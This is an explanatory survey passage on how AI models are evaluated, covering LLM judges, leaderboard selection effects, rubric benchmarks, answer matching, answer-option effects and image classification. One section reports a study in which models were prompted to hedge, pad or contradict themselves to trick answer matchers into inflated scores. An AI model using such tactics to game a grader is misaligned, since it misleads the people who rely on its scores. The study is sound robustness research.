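The sarcasm was a larger change than the factual error, since it ran through the whole answer while the error affected one claim. Even so, a test of competence should not penalize an annoying tone seven times as much as an important falsehood. The factual edits also resemble the errors in the worked example, where an answer reads well but is wrong.

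Feuer and colleagues then compared the judge's scores with results on tests that have known answers. They combined 19 such tests into SOS-Bench, with 152,380 items on world knowledge, instruction following and safety. They scored three models before and after preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers.

| Training data of the starting model | Arena-Hard-Auto | World knowledge | Instruction following | Safety |
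|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | 4.3 → 12.4 | 25.5 → 24.5 | 43.8 → 44.5 | 50.6 → 51.0 |
| Magpie | 18.0 → 40.8 | 23.6 → 21.8 | 36.6 → 38.5 | 43.9 → 48.9 |
| UltraChat | 9.2 → 13.8 | 23.2 → 21.4 | 41.4 → 39.4 | 47.9 → 48.5 |

The Magpie model's score from the LLM judge more than doubled, while its world knowledge fell slightly. No change in instruction following exceeded the margin of error, about 3.5 points for each score. A developer who looked only at the judge's scores would have seen large improvements in all three models. Earlier in training, when the models learned from example answers, larger datasets did improve all three abilities.

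Across eight leading models, Arena-Hard-Auto correlated at 0.81 with Chatbot Arena but only 0.51 with LiveBench and 0.40 with HELM, two collections of tests with known answers. LiveBench and HELM correlated at 0.94 with each other. The paper's abstract overstates this by saying that judges' preferences do not correlate with concrete measures. Correlations of 0.40 and 0.51 are weak but not zero, and eight models are too few for a precise estimate. A weak correlation could also favor instruction benchmarks, if the judge was detecting an ability that the other tests missed. The experiment with altered answers makes that explanation less convincing, at least for the judges of 2024. Feuer and colleagues warn against extending their results to all LLM-judge benchmarks, because they studied only one in detail.

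Researchers have also gamed automatic judges with replies that contain no answer at all.

### Newer judges disagree about safety

More recent judges still disagree, especially where the standard is open to interpretation. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) had six judges, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, assess the same GPT-4o mini replies to two groups of English requests. The first group had 300 requests involving regulated advice and automated decisions, such as estimating a credit score or choosing whom to hire, and the second had 56 involving violence and other obvious harms. The judges answered six yes-or-no questions about each reply, including whether it was safe.

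On the advice requests, the judges agreed about safety 74% of the time. That sounds respectable, but two judges that each called a random 85% of replies safe would agree 74.5% of the time (0.85² + 0.15²). The researchers therefore used Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{\text{observed disagreement}}{\text{disagreement expected by chance}}$$

Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. On safety, alpha was −0.04 for the advice requests and 0.60 for violence and other obvious harms.

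The judges disagreed partly because they applied different definitions of "safe". Claude Haiku labelled most of the advice unsafe on the grounds that a language model should not be giving it, while the other judges accepted most of it. A majority vote would hide this disagreement without showing which standard is right.

Individual judges were also inconsistent. Gemini labelled the Hindi translation of one reply unsafe because it lacked warnings, but labelled the English original safe even though it lacked the same warnings. In the replies the researchers read closely, Gemini was better at detecting appropriate content than omissions. Vishnubhotla and colleagues also cite 2025 research in which apologetic or wordy phrasing changed judges' safety verdicts, so style still influenced judges after 2024.

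The study has no human labels, so its results don't show which judge was right. Several of the six judges are small or older models, and the strongest current ones may agree more often. But better reasoning alone would not settle a disagreement about whether a chatbot should give financial advice.

### People as graders

Replacing LLM judges with people removes only some of these errors. Human raters also tend to prefer longer answers, and Dubois and colleagues call Chatbot Arena only a "silver standard", partly because internet users may reward surface features over accuracy. People often ask questions because they don't know the answer, so a confident mistake can easily win their vote. Early models trained to imitate ChatGPT, for instance, impressed human raters more than their abilities justified.

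People's standards also change over time. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analysed 1.26 million Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024, all comparing models whose versions had not changed. On average, 17.1% of votes were for "both are bad", and for any given pair this share rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. In 14 pairs that voters compared often in both years, it rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. Individual voters, tracked by network address, also became harsher.

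The order of the models was more stable. In 2024, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend. Paired comparisons therefore have an advantage over absolute marks, because graders judge both answers by the same standard. However, a model can win a comparison without being good enough to use.

Harder requests could explain some of the change, and the data contain no prompt text to check this directly. The trend remained after the researchers controlled for language, topic and difficulty labels. They corrected for it by subtracting the monthly changes seen in other unchanged models, which reduced a model's average trend from 1.40 points a month to 0.19.

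A published ranking can be unreliable even when the votes behind it are sound, if developers choose which results to publish. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Chatbot Arena let some companies privately test several versions of a model and release only the one they preferred. The researchers identified 27 versions that Meta tested privately in the weeks before it released Llama 4.

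A measured rating is the model's true rating plus some luck in its opponents and voters. The highest of several measured ratings is likely to include good luck. If $\hat{\beta}_k$ is the measured rating of version $k$, then for $N$ versions that vary only by chance,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max(\hat{\beta}_1, \dots, \hat{\beta}_N)\right] > \mathbb{E}[\hat{\beta}_k]$$

Singh and colleagues tested this on the live site by entering the same model twice under different names. The copies were rated 1069 and 1052, with four other models ranked between them. The 17-point gap was within the margin of error of about 20 points, so anyone who checked the margins would have treated the two as equal. With 27 identical copies and the same margin of error, the best rating would be about 20 points too high on average, though new votes after release would gradually reduce that excess. In a more realistic test,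 two different versions of a larger model were rated 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. Some of that gap may reflect a real difference in voters' preferences.

Companies can also train on the requests that visitors submit. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all Arena data. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on Arena-Hard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. Familiarity with the kind of request can therefore raise scores on open-ended tests too, as it did on IFEval. Many of the researchers disclosed that they worked for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, but the experiment with identical copies does not depend on their opinion of the site.

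### Stricter scoring rules

Evaluators can leave less to the grader's judgment by setting stricter rules, but stricter rules can cover fewer kinds of requests.

Checking answers with a program, as IFEval does, is the strictest grading option. An answer's charm or length cannot affect the result unless the program measures it, but a program cannot judge tact or fairness. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, note that such checks are unavailable for creative writing, open-ended questions and complex tasks with several good outcomes.

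Grading against a reference answer allows more varied wording. In the maths trials, giving GPT-4 a reference answer reduced the share of wrong answers it accepted from 70% to 15%, though these rates come from only 20 trials. In the worked example, a judge that accepted 70% of wrong answers would shrink the 10-point gap between the two models to 2.5 points, while one that accepted 15% would shrink it to 8 points. Answer matching, which uses a reference in this way, agrees closely with human graders. It works for questions with a definite answer but much less well for a summary or a plan, because a grader may reject a good reply that differs from the reference.

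A rubric can cover these longer replies because it does not prescribe the wording. The best-known example is HealthBench, which OpenAI built with 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries. It has 5,000 health conversations, and Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* reports 48,562 separate criteria, nearly ten per conversation. The model under test writes the next reply, and GPT-4.1 checks whether it meets each criterion.

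OpenAI compared GPT-4.1's grading decisions with those of doctors. The model agreed with doctors about as often as they agreed with one another, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. This is good evidence that the model can stand in for a doctor as a grader, but it does not make the scores as reliable as an answer key. When doctors disagree about whether a reply meets a criterion, the right score is uncertain even if the model matches a typical doctor.

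HealthBench can also reveal failures that an average score would hide. The survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that worst-case performance was a third lower than average, and that models were still unreliable in emergencies and at asking for missing information. Asking for missing information would be hard to test with a multiple-choice question, because the options would show the model that something was missing.

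How well a rubric works depends on its wording. In Vishnubhotla and colleagues' study, the judges agreed strongly on whether a reply to a request about violence or another obvious harm was a refusal (alpha of 0.90), but hardly at all on whether it was culturally sensitive (0.03). Judges can see a refusal in the text, but they have to interpret whether a reply is culturally sensitive. A criterion such as "tells the patient to call an ambulance" should therefore be more reliable than "is safe", but it applies to fewer conversations.

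A judge may ignore even a clear rubric. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, gave 13 judges, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, a written safety policy and then changed it. Under one new version, all mentions of self-harm counted as safe and all mentions of sexual content as unsafe. On 779 prompts in four languages, the new policies should have changed more than 15% of verdicts, but only about 5% changed. The judges were also about as accurate with no policy as with the original one, so their agreement with human labels did not show that they were using it.

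The judges applied the new definitions better when the task did not mention safety. When Alloula and colleagues asked them to sort the same prompts into "1" and "2", using the same definitions, more than twice as many verdicts changed as when the task mentioned safety. Most judges could also apply an absurd policy under which only ball sports were unsafe. GPT-4 had shown a similar pattern when it was the model being tested in Li and colleagues' experiment, handling arbitrary labels but struggling with reversed ones. An LLM judge also follows instructions, so it can fail in the same way as the models it grades.

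These experiments concern safety, where developers train models to hold firm views, so judges may follow a medical or writing rubric more faithfully. An evaluator can check this by reversing one criterion and counting how many verdicts change. The work of writing the criteria is harder to avoid. HealthBench needed 262 physicians to cover 5,000 conversations in one field, while Chatbot Arena accepts any prompt its visitors type.

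## The same questions asked with and without answer options

A model might score 85% on a multiple-choice science exam and 50% on a set of open-ended requests. The answer options could explain the gap, but so could differences in subject, difficulty or grading. To isolate the effect of the options, researchers ask a model the same questions twice, once with the options and once without. Both scores then reflect the same question difficulty and the same gaps in the model's knowledge.

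Pairing also shows which results changed. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right with options and 60 without. The same totals can come from very different results:

| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Right both ways | 60 | 45 |
| Right only with options | 20 | 35 |
| Right only without options | 0 | 15 |
| Wrong both ways | 20 | 5 |

In case A, the options only make the test easier. In case B, half the results change and the model gets 15 questions right only without options, so the two formats may measure partly different things. McNemar's test, a standard check for paired results, uses only the questions whose result changed to test whether the changes favor one format more than chance would explain. *From Small to Large* applied it to twelve models on 2,576 medical questions, and every model did significantly worse without options.

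Removing the answer options can lower every score, change how models rank, or change which questions a model gets right. A study can find one of these effects without the others.

### How much the options alone reveal

Chandak and colleagues first trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to pick the right answer from the options alone, then tested it on items it had not trained on. It scored 39% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, and 41% on MMLU-Pro, where guessing gives 10%. Rescaled so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect score is 1, these results are 0.19 and 0.34, so the options reveal more about the answers in MMLU-Pro, the harder benchmark. Such clues are difficult to remove. The trained classifier scored 87% on HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test that models could often answer from the options alone, and 93% on GoldenSwag, a corrected version of it.

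Some of the clues are easy to see. One MMLU-Pro question asks which parts of a eukaryotic cell a bacterium lacks. The right option lists six structures, and each of the other nine lists three. Another asks for the total change in entropy when a gas expands, and the right option is "0", the only one without a unit.

A model doesn't necessarily use such a clue. Gemma 3 27B got the entropy question wrong because it calculated the gas's entropy change, about 2.9 J/K, but left out the surroundings. It then picked the nearest option, 3.2. Without options, it gave the same wrong value. Qwen3-4B, prompted without special training, also scored only 23% on MMLU-Pro when it saw only the options, not the questions.

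The classifier's accuracy includes lucky guesses, so it can overstate the share of questions that a model could answer without seeing the question, though Chandak and colleagues describe it as a lower bound on that share. A classifier that knew the answers to 19% of MMLU questions and guessed the rest would score 39%. The experiment therefore shows that the options contain usable clues, but measuring how much models gain from them requires asking the same questions with and without options.

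### Answer matching

Chandak and colleagues scored the same questions without options by using answer matching. The model under test receives only the question and writes an answer. A second model, the matcher, receives the question, that answer and the reference answer, which is the option marked correct in the multiple-choice test. The matcher is instructed to judge whether the two answers mean the same thing, without assessing correctness. An answer may be more specific than the reference ("Labrador" for "dog"), but it must cover everything in the reference, and numbers must agree to within 1%.

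An LLM judge without a reference answer has to check whether a response is right, which can be as hard as solving the problem, while a matcher given the reference answer may only need to recognise a paraphrase or convert a unit.

To compare these methods, the researchers measured agreement with Scott's π, which corrects for chance much as Krippendorff's alpha does. Let $P_o$ be the share of answers on which two graders agree, and let $p$ and $q$ be the shares that each marks correct. Then

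$$\pi = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}, \qquad P_e = \left(\frac{p+q}{2}\right)^2 + \left(1 - \frac{p+q}{2}\right)^2$$

Here $P_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, and π has the same scale as alpha. If a model is right 70% of the time, a grader that marks every answer as correct agrees with the truth on 70% of answers but has a π of −0.18.

MATH, a set of competition problems, suits this comparison because a program can check free-form answers and a multiple-choice version exists. Chandak and colleagues gave its hardest problems to Qwen2.5-7B and compared several scoring methods with the program's grades for the free-form answers.

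| Scoring method | Scott's π |
|---|---|
| Answer matching by DeepSeek V3 (671 billion parameters) | 0.98 |
| Answer matching by Qwen3 (1.7 billion) | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek V3 as a judge, without a reference | 0.72 |
| Model judges each option separately as true or false | 0.43 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Likelihood of each option | 0.07 |

A π close to 0.26 would result, for example, if a model wrote the right answer to 50 of 100 problems, picked the right option for 75, and was either right both times or wrong both times on 65. Chance agreement would be 0.625² + 0.375² = 0.53, so π would be (0.65 − 0.53)/(1 − 0.53), or about 0.25.

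This comparison puts multiple choice at a disadvantage relative to answer matching. The matcher and the program graded the same text, but the multiple-choice result came from a separate attempt, and a model may not give the same answer twice even in the same format. However, random variation between attempts would produce about as many disagreements in each direction. In 85% of the disagreements, the model had picked the right option and written a wrong answer, so the options must have helped.

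Few subjects have a program that can check answers. For MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, two of the researchers graded free answers against the references. They graded 800 answers on MMLU-Pro and 792 on GPQA-Diamond, from GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-32B. They used web searches and calculators, and spent about five minutes on each GPQA question. Recent matchers agreed with the two graders about as well as the graders agreed with each other, and even Qwen3-4B came close. LLM judges without a reference did worse, and over 80% of the best judge's errors were wrong answers accepted as right.

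A model can therefore compare two answers about as well as a person can. The result doesn't show whether the reference answer is right, since the human graders used the same one.

Chandak and colleagues left open whether a model could trick the matcher with a vague answer or several answers at once. Khatore, Sridharan and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming the Answer Matcher*, tested this on questions from the same two benchmarks. They had two models pad their answers, hedge between several possibilities when unsure, or give the right answer and then contradict it. These tricks generally lowered scores, but the smallest matcher, Gemma 2 2B, gave inflated scores and accepted every answer in some sets.

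Yes-or-no verdicts were harder to game than partial credit. On GPQA-Diamond, hedging turned a fail into a pass on at most 9% of questions, but it raised the score on up to 49% when matchers scored answers between 0 and 1. The hedging instructions were the same for every question, so a developer who trained a model against a particular matcher might have more success.

### When models change places

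Chandak and colleagues used answer matching to compare 17 models on questions that people had judged answerable without options. On GPQA-Diamond, scores fell by more than 20 points without the options, and the best model scored 60%. Gemma 3 27B and a 70-billion-parameter Llama trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs fell considerably in the MMLU-Pro rankings, while WizardLM 2 and Llama 4 Scout dropped in the GPQA-Diamond rankings. GPT-4.1 nano, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku rose in rank, perhaps because their developers had tuned them for chat, where users seldom supply options. Switching to a different matcher did not significantly change the rankings, so the choice of matcher probably doesn't explain these shifts.

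A general drop in scores is not enough to change the order. Suppose model A leads model B on free answers, with scores $F_A$ and $F_B$, and let $G_A$ and $G_B$ be the points that each gains from seeing options. B overtakes A on the multiple-choice test only if

$$G_B - G_A > F_A - F_B$$

Random guessing cannot reverse A's lead on average. With $k$ options, it shrinks the lead to $(k-1)/k$ of its size. For the lead to reverse, the models have to differ in how well they use the options, beyond what guessing would give them.

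Two of the paired studies contain clear reversals:

| Test | Model | With options (%) | Without (%) | Gain from options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 670 atmospheric science problems | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.1 | 45.8 | 42 |
| | GPT-5.5 | 80.1 | 53.0 | 27 |
| 2,576 medical questions | MedGemma 27B | 86 | 49 | 38 |
| | Mistral Large 3 | 85 | 57 | 28 |

In the atmospheric science test by Ran and colleagues, GPT-5.5 led by 7 points when the models had to compute an answer and trailed by 8 when they could choose one. Faulty answer keys affected 19 of the test's 67 templates, and these scores include the affected problems. The medical scores come from *From Small to Large*. Mistral's score without options is approximate because I worked it out from the study's cost figures. The two versions of MedGemma, which Google specialised for medicine, lost more than any of the other ten models when the options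 were removed. A hospital that chose between models by their multiple-choice scores could therefore pick the one that is worse at producing a diagnosis.

Removing the answer options can also leave the ranking of systems unchanged. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* reports a test of six chatbots with web search on one day's BBC News stories. The chatbots answered 25 questions for each of six regional services, both with five answer options and without, giving 850 paired results. Three language models graded the free answers and all agreed on 805 of them. Accuracy was 86.9% with options and 70.2–71.1% without, depending on the grader, but the chatbots ranked in the same order. Guessing would account for about 6 points of the roughly 16-point difference in accuracy.

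The ranking probably stayed stable partly because each question asked for a specific fact, such as a date or the city hosting peace talks, so graders could easily recognise a right answer. The chatbots also varied widely in ability, with multiple-choice accuracy ranging from 69.0% to 95.6% in the main two-week study. The weaker ones generally lost more accuracy without options, which widened the gaps. However, the top two were less than a percentage point apart in that study, so their unchanged order in a one-day sample could be luck. A change of format is therefore most likely to change scores but not rankings when questions have one short answer and stronger models depend less on the options. It is more likely to change the order of models that have similar scores and differ in training.

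### The same score from different questions

Two methods can give nearly the same average and still disagree about individual questions. On MATH, Qwen2.5-7B scored about 50% when it judged each option separately and about 52% with answer matching. But the π for the separate judgements was only 0.43, so the model often got credit for different problems under the two methods.

In *ClinEdge*, Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (2026) found changes in both directions. Their benchmark has 32 difficult cases from real patients, mostly in orthopaedics, and nearly all include an X-ray or other image. Six cases appear both as multiple-choice questions and as questions without answer options. Seven systems, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, answered both versions through their public chat pages, which gave 42 pairs of responses. An orthopaedic surgeon graded the responses, and a panel of 19 doctors reviewed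 the grades. The verdict differed in 16 pairs, with ten passing only as free answers and six only as multiple choice.

The grading notes suggest why answer options could help or hurt. In a case with two fractures, only two systems wrote an acceptable answer, and the others missed the second fracture or failed to diagnose the injury at all. Four systems picked the right option, and the grader noted that the options helped them. But a system could pass a free-answer question by describing every reasonable plan, while a multiple-choice question forced it to choose one.

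This is weak evidence that format changed the verdicts. A single neck case accounts for six of the ten changes that favoured free answers. Each system answered each version only once. Sharma and colleagues also saw systems give different answers to the same case on different dates, so some verdicts might have changed if they had asked again. They also marked multiple choice unusually strictly, requiring a system to read the images correctly and reason soundly as well as pick the right option. In one case, all seven systems picked the right option, but three still failed. Ordinary marking would probably have made the options look more helpful.

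*LongAudioSpan* (Huang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) offers much more data. Its automated pipeline wrote 1,080 questions about 360 recordings, which last from ten minutes to over two hours, and produced a multiple-choice and an open version of each question. LLM judges scored the open answers against rubrics. The researchers then tested five proprietary models from Google and Alibaba and measured how well success on the multiple-choice version predicted the rubric score.

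They used the area under the curve (AUC). Pick at random one question that the model got right with options and one that it got wrong, and let $r_+$ and $r_-$ be the rubric scores of its open answers to them. Then

$$\text{AUC} = P(r_+ > r_-) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(r_+ = r_-)$$

An AUC of 1 means that the model's open answers were better on every question it got right with options than on any question it got wrong, and 0.5 means that the multiple-choice result does not help predict which open answers are better. Across the five models, the AUC was 0.65. Their open answers averaged 53.8 out of 100 on questions they got right with options and 34.1 on questions they got wrong.

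Huang and colleagues also sorted the pairs by whether the open answer was a clear pass (at least 80% of the marks) or a clear fail (at most 20%).

| Result | Share of pairs (%) |
|---|---|
| Right with options, open answer passes | 21 |
| Right with options, open answer fails | 19 |
| Wrong with options, open answer passes | 6 |
| Wrong with options, open answer fails | 15 |
| Open answer in between | 39 |

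The effect of answer options depended on the kind of question. On questions about when something happened, the models' scores without options were only 53% of their scores with them. In one recording, a customer's testimonial begins at 08:12. All five models picked that time from the options, but none produced it without them, although two quoted the testimonial's opening line. On counting questions, the models did badly in both formats, so the options gave them little help. Options could also hurt performance. On one summary question, all five models answered correctly in their own words but got the multiple-choice version wrong, where four chose a more dramatic distractor.

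The AUC of 0.65 probably understates how closely the two abilities are related. If the models guessed at random whenever they didn't know an answer, about 15% of their correct choices would be lucky guesses. The rubrics also require more than the multiple-choice questions do. They give marks for supporting details, 92% of which need a timestamp, and a correct detail without one earns only half its marks. Part of the mismatch therefore comes from the more demanding test rather than the missing options.

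### What else changes when the options disappear

Raman and colleagues removed questions that depend on their options, but *From Small to Large* kept all 2,576 of its questions in both formats. The average score fell from 82.3% with options to 50.9% without them, but these averages include questions such as "In mandibular primary second molar the true statement is", which nobody could answer without seeing the options.

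Chandak and colleagues did remove such questions. For MMLU-Pro, a language model cut about 12,000 questions to 5,500, and human graders then kept 493 of the 800 they examined. They also kept 126 of the 198 GPQA-Diamond questions. This filtering makes the fall of more than 20 points more convincing, but it also skewed the remaining MMLU-Pro questions towards science and engineering, where answers are often numbers. Far fewer law, psychology and history questions remained, so the results are a poor guide to how format affects scores in those subjects.

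The researchers also ranked the models on the unfiltered questions. More models changed rank on MMLU-Pro, with Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-32B dropping considerably. Some of the additional changes may come from questions that have no clear answer without their options.

Other questions are clear but have several valid answers. A matcher with one reference answer can reject a correct answer that differs from it. Suppose a model answers correctly 80% of the time, and a quarter of those correct answers are valid alternatives to the reference. Answer matching would score it at 60%. With options, only one of which is valid, the model could easily score 80% or more, so the apparent 20-point effect of format would come entirely from an incomplete answer key. Designers can list several reference answers or write questions with only one possible answer, as OpenAI did for SimpleQA, a set of short factual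 questions.

Answer options can also show a model what kind of answer is acceptable. *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (2026) corrupted the input until the right response was to abstain. Two Qwen models abstained 57–72% of the time when abstaining was one of the options, but 8–22% when they had to write their own replies. They may have detected the corruption more often than their written replies suggest.

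How strictly answers are graded affects the size of any gap between formats, though less when answers are definite. When Ran and colleagues widened the tolerance for computed answers from 5% to 20%, GPT-5.5's score rose only from 49.6% to 53.0%, so near misses explain little of the 27-point gap between its two formats. The three graders in the news study also differed by less than a point overall. Strictness matters more for descriptions, as Piercy and colleagues found when they let judges accept half-correct answers about videos. Exact matching is riskier still. *What Does Your Short-Answer VQA Score Actually Measure?* (2026), which concerns questions about images, points out that exact matching can reject an answer with an acceptable meaning because its wording does not fit the expected form.

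Partial credit makes rubric scores for open answers hard to compare with multiple-choice scores. An average rubric score of 50 could mean that a model answered half the questions perfectly or that it answered all of them half right, whereas a multiple-choice score of 50% means that it picked the right option on half the questions. A paired study can avoid this problem by setting a pass mark for the open answers, but the result then depends on the mark chosen.

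Finally, a model may have seen the questions before, an advantage that remains when the options are removed. In *From Small to Large*, models tried to reconstruct each medical question from its options, and the strongest succeeded on about a quarter. With options, the twelve models scored an average of 7.4 points higher on the questions they could reconstruct than on the others. Without options, the difference was 14.5 points. Questions that are easy to answer may also be easy to reconstruct, so this does not prove that the models had memorised them. But if memorisation is part of the explanation, it helped more when the models had to write their own answers.

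## What classification tests catch that open-ended tests miss

Answer options can inflate a model's score, but open-ended answers can also hide failures. Suppose a birdwatcher sends a chatbot a photo of a Laysan albatross, and it replies with two paragraphs about a large seabird that glides for hours over the open ocean. A rater would probably approve, since every sentence is true, but the reply doesn't show whether the model can tell a Laysan albatross from a black-footed one. A classification test does, because the model has to choose between the two names.

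### What a label forces a model to do

A classification test requires the model to choose a label for every item. ImageNet, for example, is a collection of photos sorted into 1,000 classes. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) used an ImageNet prompt that includes the instruction "If uncertain, guess the most likely class." In an open-ended answer, a model can stay vague, and a grader may not notice what it left out.

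A model could describe birds convincingly in general terms and still be unreliable at identifying them. In *Benchmarking Large Vision-Language Models on Fine-Grained Image Tasks*, Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave bird photos to InternVL3, an open chat model that accepts images. It scored 99.8% on multiple-choice questions that only required telling birds from other classes of animal, such as insects. It scored 90.8% when the options were different genera, such as albatross and gull, and 61.2% when they were species of the same genus. On yes-or-no questions about species, it scored 62.5%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

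A label test can also include a chosen number of examples of each class. ImageNet's validation set has 50 photos per class, however rare the object is in everyday life. Open-ended tests often use requests roughly as users send them, so they contain few rare cases. If one request in 500 concerns poisonous plants, a test the size of AlpacaEval, which has 805 instructions, would include one or two. A model that got them wrong would lose about 0.2 percentage points.

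With enough examples of each class, an evaluator can calculate how often the model recognises that class, which is known as recall:

$$\text{recall}_c = \frac{\text{items of class } c \text{ that the model labels } c}{\text{all items of class } c}$$

Averaging recall over the classes gives a rare class the same weight as a common one, and the recall for each class shows where the errors are. Breaking scores down by bird feature also shows this. InternVL3 was right about eye colour 84.6% of the time but about tail shape only 10.4%.

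Finally, writing style doesn't affect classification scores. An LLM judge may penalize an irritating tone more than a false statement, but a classification test checks only whether the model chose the right label, such as "Laysan albatross". Short free answers graded against an answer key have some of these advantages too, so the contrast is partly between checking a specific answer and judging a whole reply.

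### Chat models that could not name what they saw

Image classification is the best-documented case of otherwise impressive chat models failing at a basic task. *Why are Visually-Grounded Language Models Bad at Image Classification?* (Zhang, Unell et al., 2024) compared ten chat models with CLIP, an older kind of vision model. CLIP converts the image and each class name into lists of numbers and picks the name whose numbers are closest to the image's. Many chat models use a version of CLIP as their vision component, so in principle they should classify images at least as well.

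In the open setting, the prompt asked what type of object was in the photo. In the closed setting, it also listed the class names. An answer counted as correct if it contained the true label. The table gives accuracy in per cent for three commercial models and CLIP-L, the version of CLIP used in several of the open chat models.

| Model and setting | ImageNet (1,000 classes) | Flowers102 (102) | StanfordCars (196) | Caltech101 (101) |
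|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, open | 48.5 | 51.0 | 0.1 | 61.0 |
| GPT-4, closed | 60.6 | 79.9 | 58.2 | 94.2 |
| Gemini Pro, closed | 56.0 | 62.0 | 66.6 | 91.6 |
| Claude 3 Opus, closed | 51.1 | 58.3 | 45.1 | 90.9 |
| CLIP-L, closed | 74.8 | 76.0 | 77.5 | 95.8 |

GPT-4 beat CLIP-L on flowers but trailed it by 14 points on ImageNet and 19 on cars. Its 0.1% score on cars in the open setting is mostly a grading problem, because the labels give a car's make, model and year, and a sensible reply such as "a silver Audi coupe" doesn't contain that exact text.

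To find the cause, Zhang and colleagues worked mainly with two open models. One was LLaVA 1.5 7B, which uses CLIP-L itself as its vision component and scored only 22.8% on ImageNet in the open setting. They tested six explanations:

- Prompt wording: rewording the question changed LLaVA's ImageNet score by about 3 points at most. Step-by-step reasoning raised GPT-4's closed score only from 60.6% to 62.2%.
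- Length of the list: with 100 candidate classes, LLaVA scored 46.6% and CLIP-L 92.7%. With two, they scored 94.3% and 99.8%, so the gap in points shrank, but LLaVA still made more than 20 times as many errors.
- Answers outside the list: the researchers ruled these out by calculating the probability of every class name and taking the highest. The best version of this method raised LLaVA to 47.6%.
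- Lost information: a simple classifier trained on the activations in LLaVA's last layer scored 77.1%, compared with 85.2% for one trained on CLIP-L's output. Most of the necessary information was therefore still in the model.
- Training to write text: LLaVA reached 85.7% after training on ImageNet photos with the class name as the text to write, so having to express a label in words was no obstacle.
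- Training data: LLaVA scored 82.7% on classes whose names appeared more than 10,000 times in its training data, but 3.0% on those that appeared fewer than 10 times.

The last result is the strongest evidence that the training data were responsible. CLIP-L did no better on the classes that were common in LLaVA's data, which suggests that those classes were not simply easier to recognise. The rank correlation between a class's frequency in that data and accuracy on the class was 0.76 for LLaVA and −0.13 for CLIP-L, and it fell to −0.02 for LLaVA after training on ImageNet. The finding depended on having a score for each class, because a model that was mediocre at everything could also have averaged 22.8%.

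Zhang and colleagues then trained LLaVA on a mixture of 1.28 million ImageNet examples and its original 665,000 instruction examples, which raised its ImageNet score to 84.4%. To see whether this helped with other questions, they wrote ImageWikiQA, a set of 2,000 four-option questions that require recognising an object the question doesn't name, such as where the animal in a photo (a guinea pig) comes from. LLaVA's score on these questions rose from 38.0% to 49.8%. Poor recognition had evidently limited its earlier score, but the questions concern ImageNet objects, so this is weaker evidence about images in general.

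Training on the ImageNet examples alone lowered the ImageWikiQA score to 30.6%. A developer who optimized only for the classification score could therefore have made the model worse at answering questions.

### How much of the gap remains

Newer chat models classify images better. In *How Well Does GPT-4o Understand Vision?*, Ramachandran, Atanov and colleagues (2025) gave models the full list of ImageNet classes. GPT-4o scored 77.2%, Gemini 2.0 Flash 74.8% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 62.9%. A larger CLIP-style model scored 84.4% and a specialist classifier 90.9%. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 55.9%, but it did better when each prompt contained fewer images, so its low score came partly from the test procedure.

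*Revisiting MLLMs* (2024) concluded that the newest chat models had caught up with CLIP-style ones. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, point out that this comparison used multiple choice with at most 26 options. They tested GPT-4o on 625 ImageNet photos with different lists of options. GPT-4o scored 99.6% with four options and random distractors, 90.7% with four options that a specialist classifier tended to confuse, and 74.7% with all 1,000 classes. A label test with an easy list can therefore hide the same failure that a vague free answer hides.

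Kisel and colleagues also blame ImageNet's labels. They had annotators list every ImageNet object in each validation photo from 625 classes. About 38% of the photos contained objects from more than one class. In nearly 10%, the original label was not among the new labels, and another 4% showed no ImageNet object. They then gave models credit for naming any of the listed objects.

| Model | Original labels (%) | New labels (%) |
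|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision 72B | 62.0 | 70.6 |
| Qwen3-VL 235B | 68.7 | 76.7 |
| GPT-4o | 76.4 | 82.4 |
| SigLIP 2 (CLIP-style) | 84.1 | 87.1 |
| EVA-02 (trained on ImageNet labels) | 90.1 | 90.0 |

EVA-02's lead over GPT-4o fell from 13.7 points to 7.7. Some of the original lead came from learning ImageNet's labeling patterns, including the mistakes. On photos where a single new label contradicted the old one, EVA-02 scored 26.8%, while the chat model InternVL3.5 scored 39.0%.

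The paper's abstract attributes much of the reported weakness of chat models to faulty labels and procedures. For GPT-4o, correcting the labels removed a little under half of the gap. The remaining gap is 7.7 points, or 8.0 without the photos that have no valid label, which the new scores count as correct for every model. The gap could be wider on the full dataset, because the annotators skipped most wildlife classes that require expert knowledge, and InternVL3 did badly on close relatives. Developers have since released much stronger models than GPT-4o, so these figures are weak evidence about the size of the gap today.

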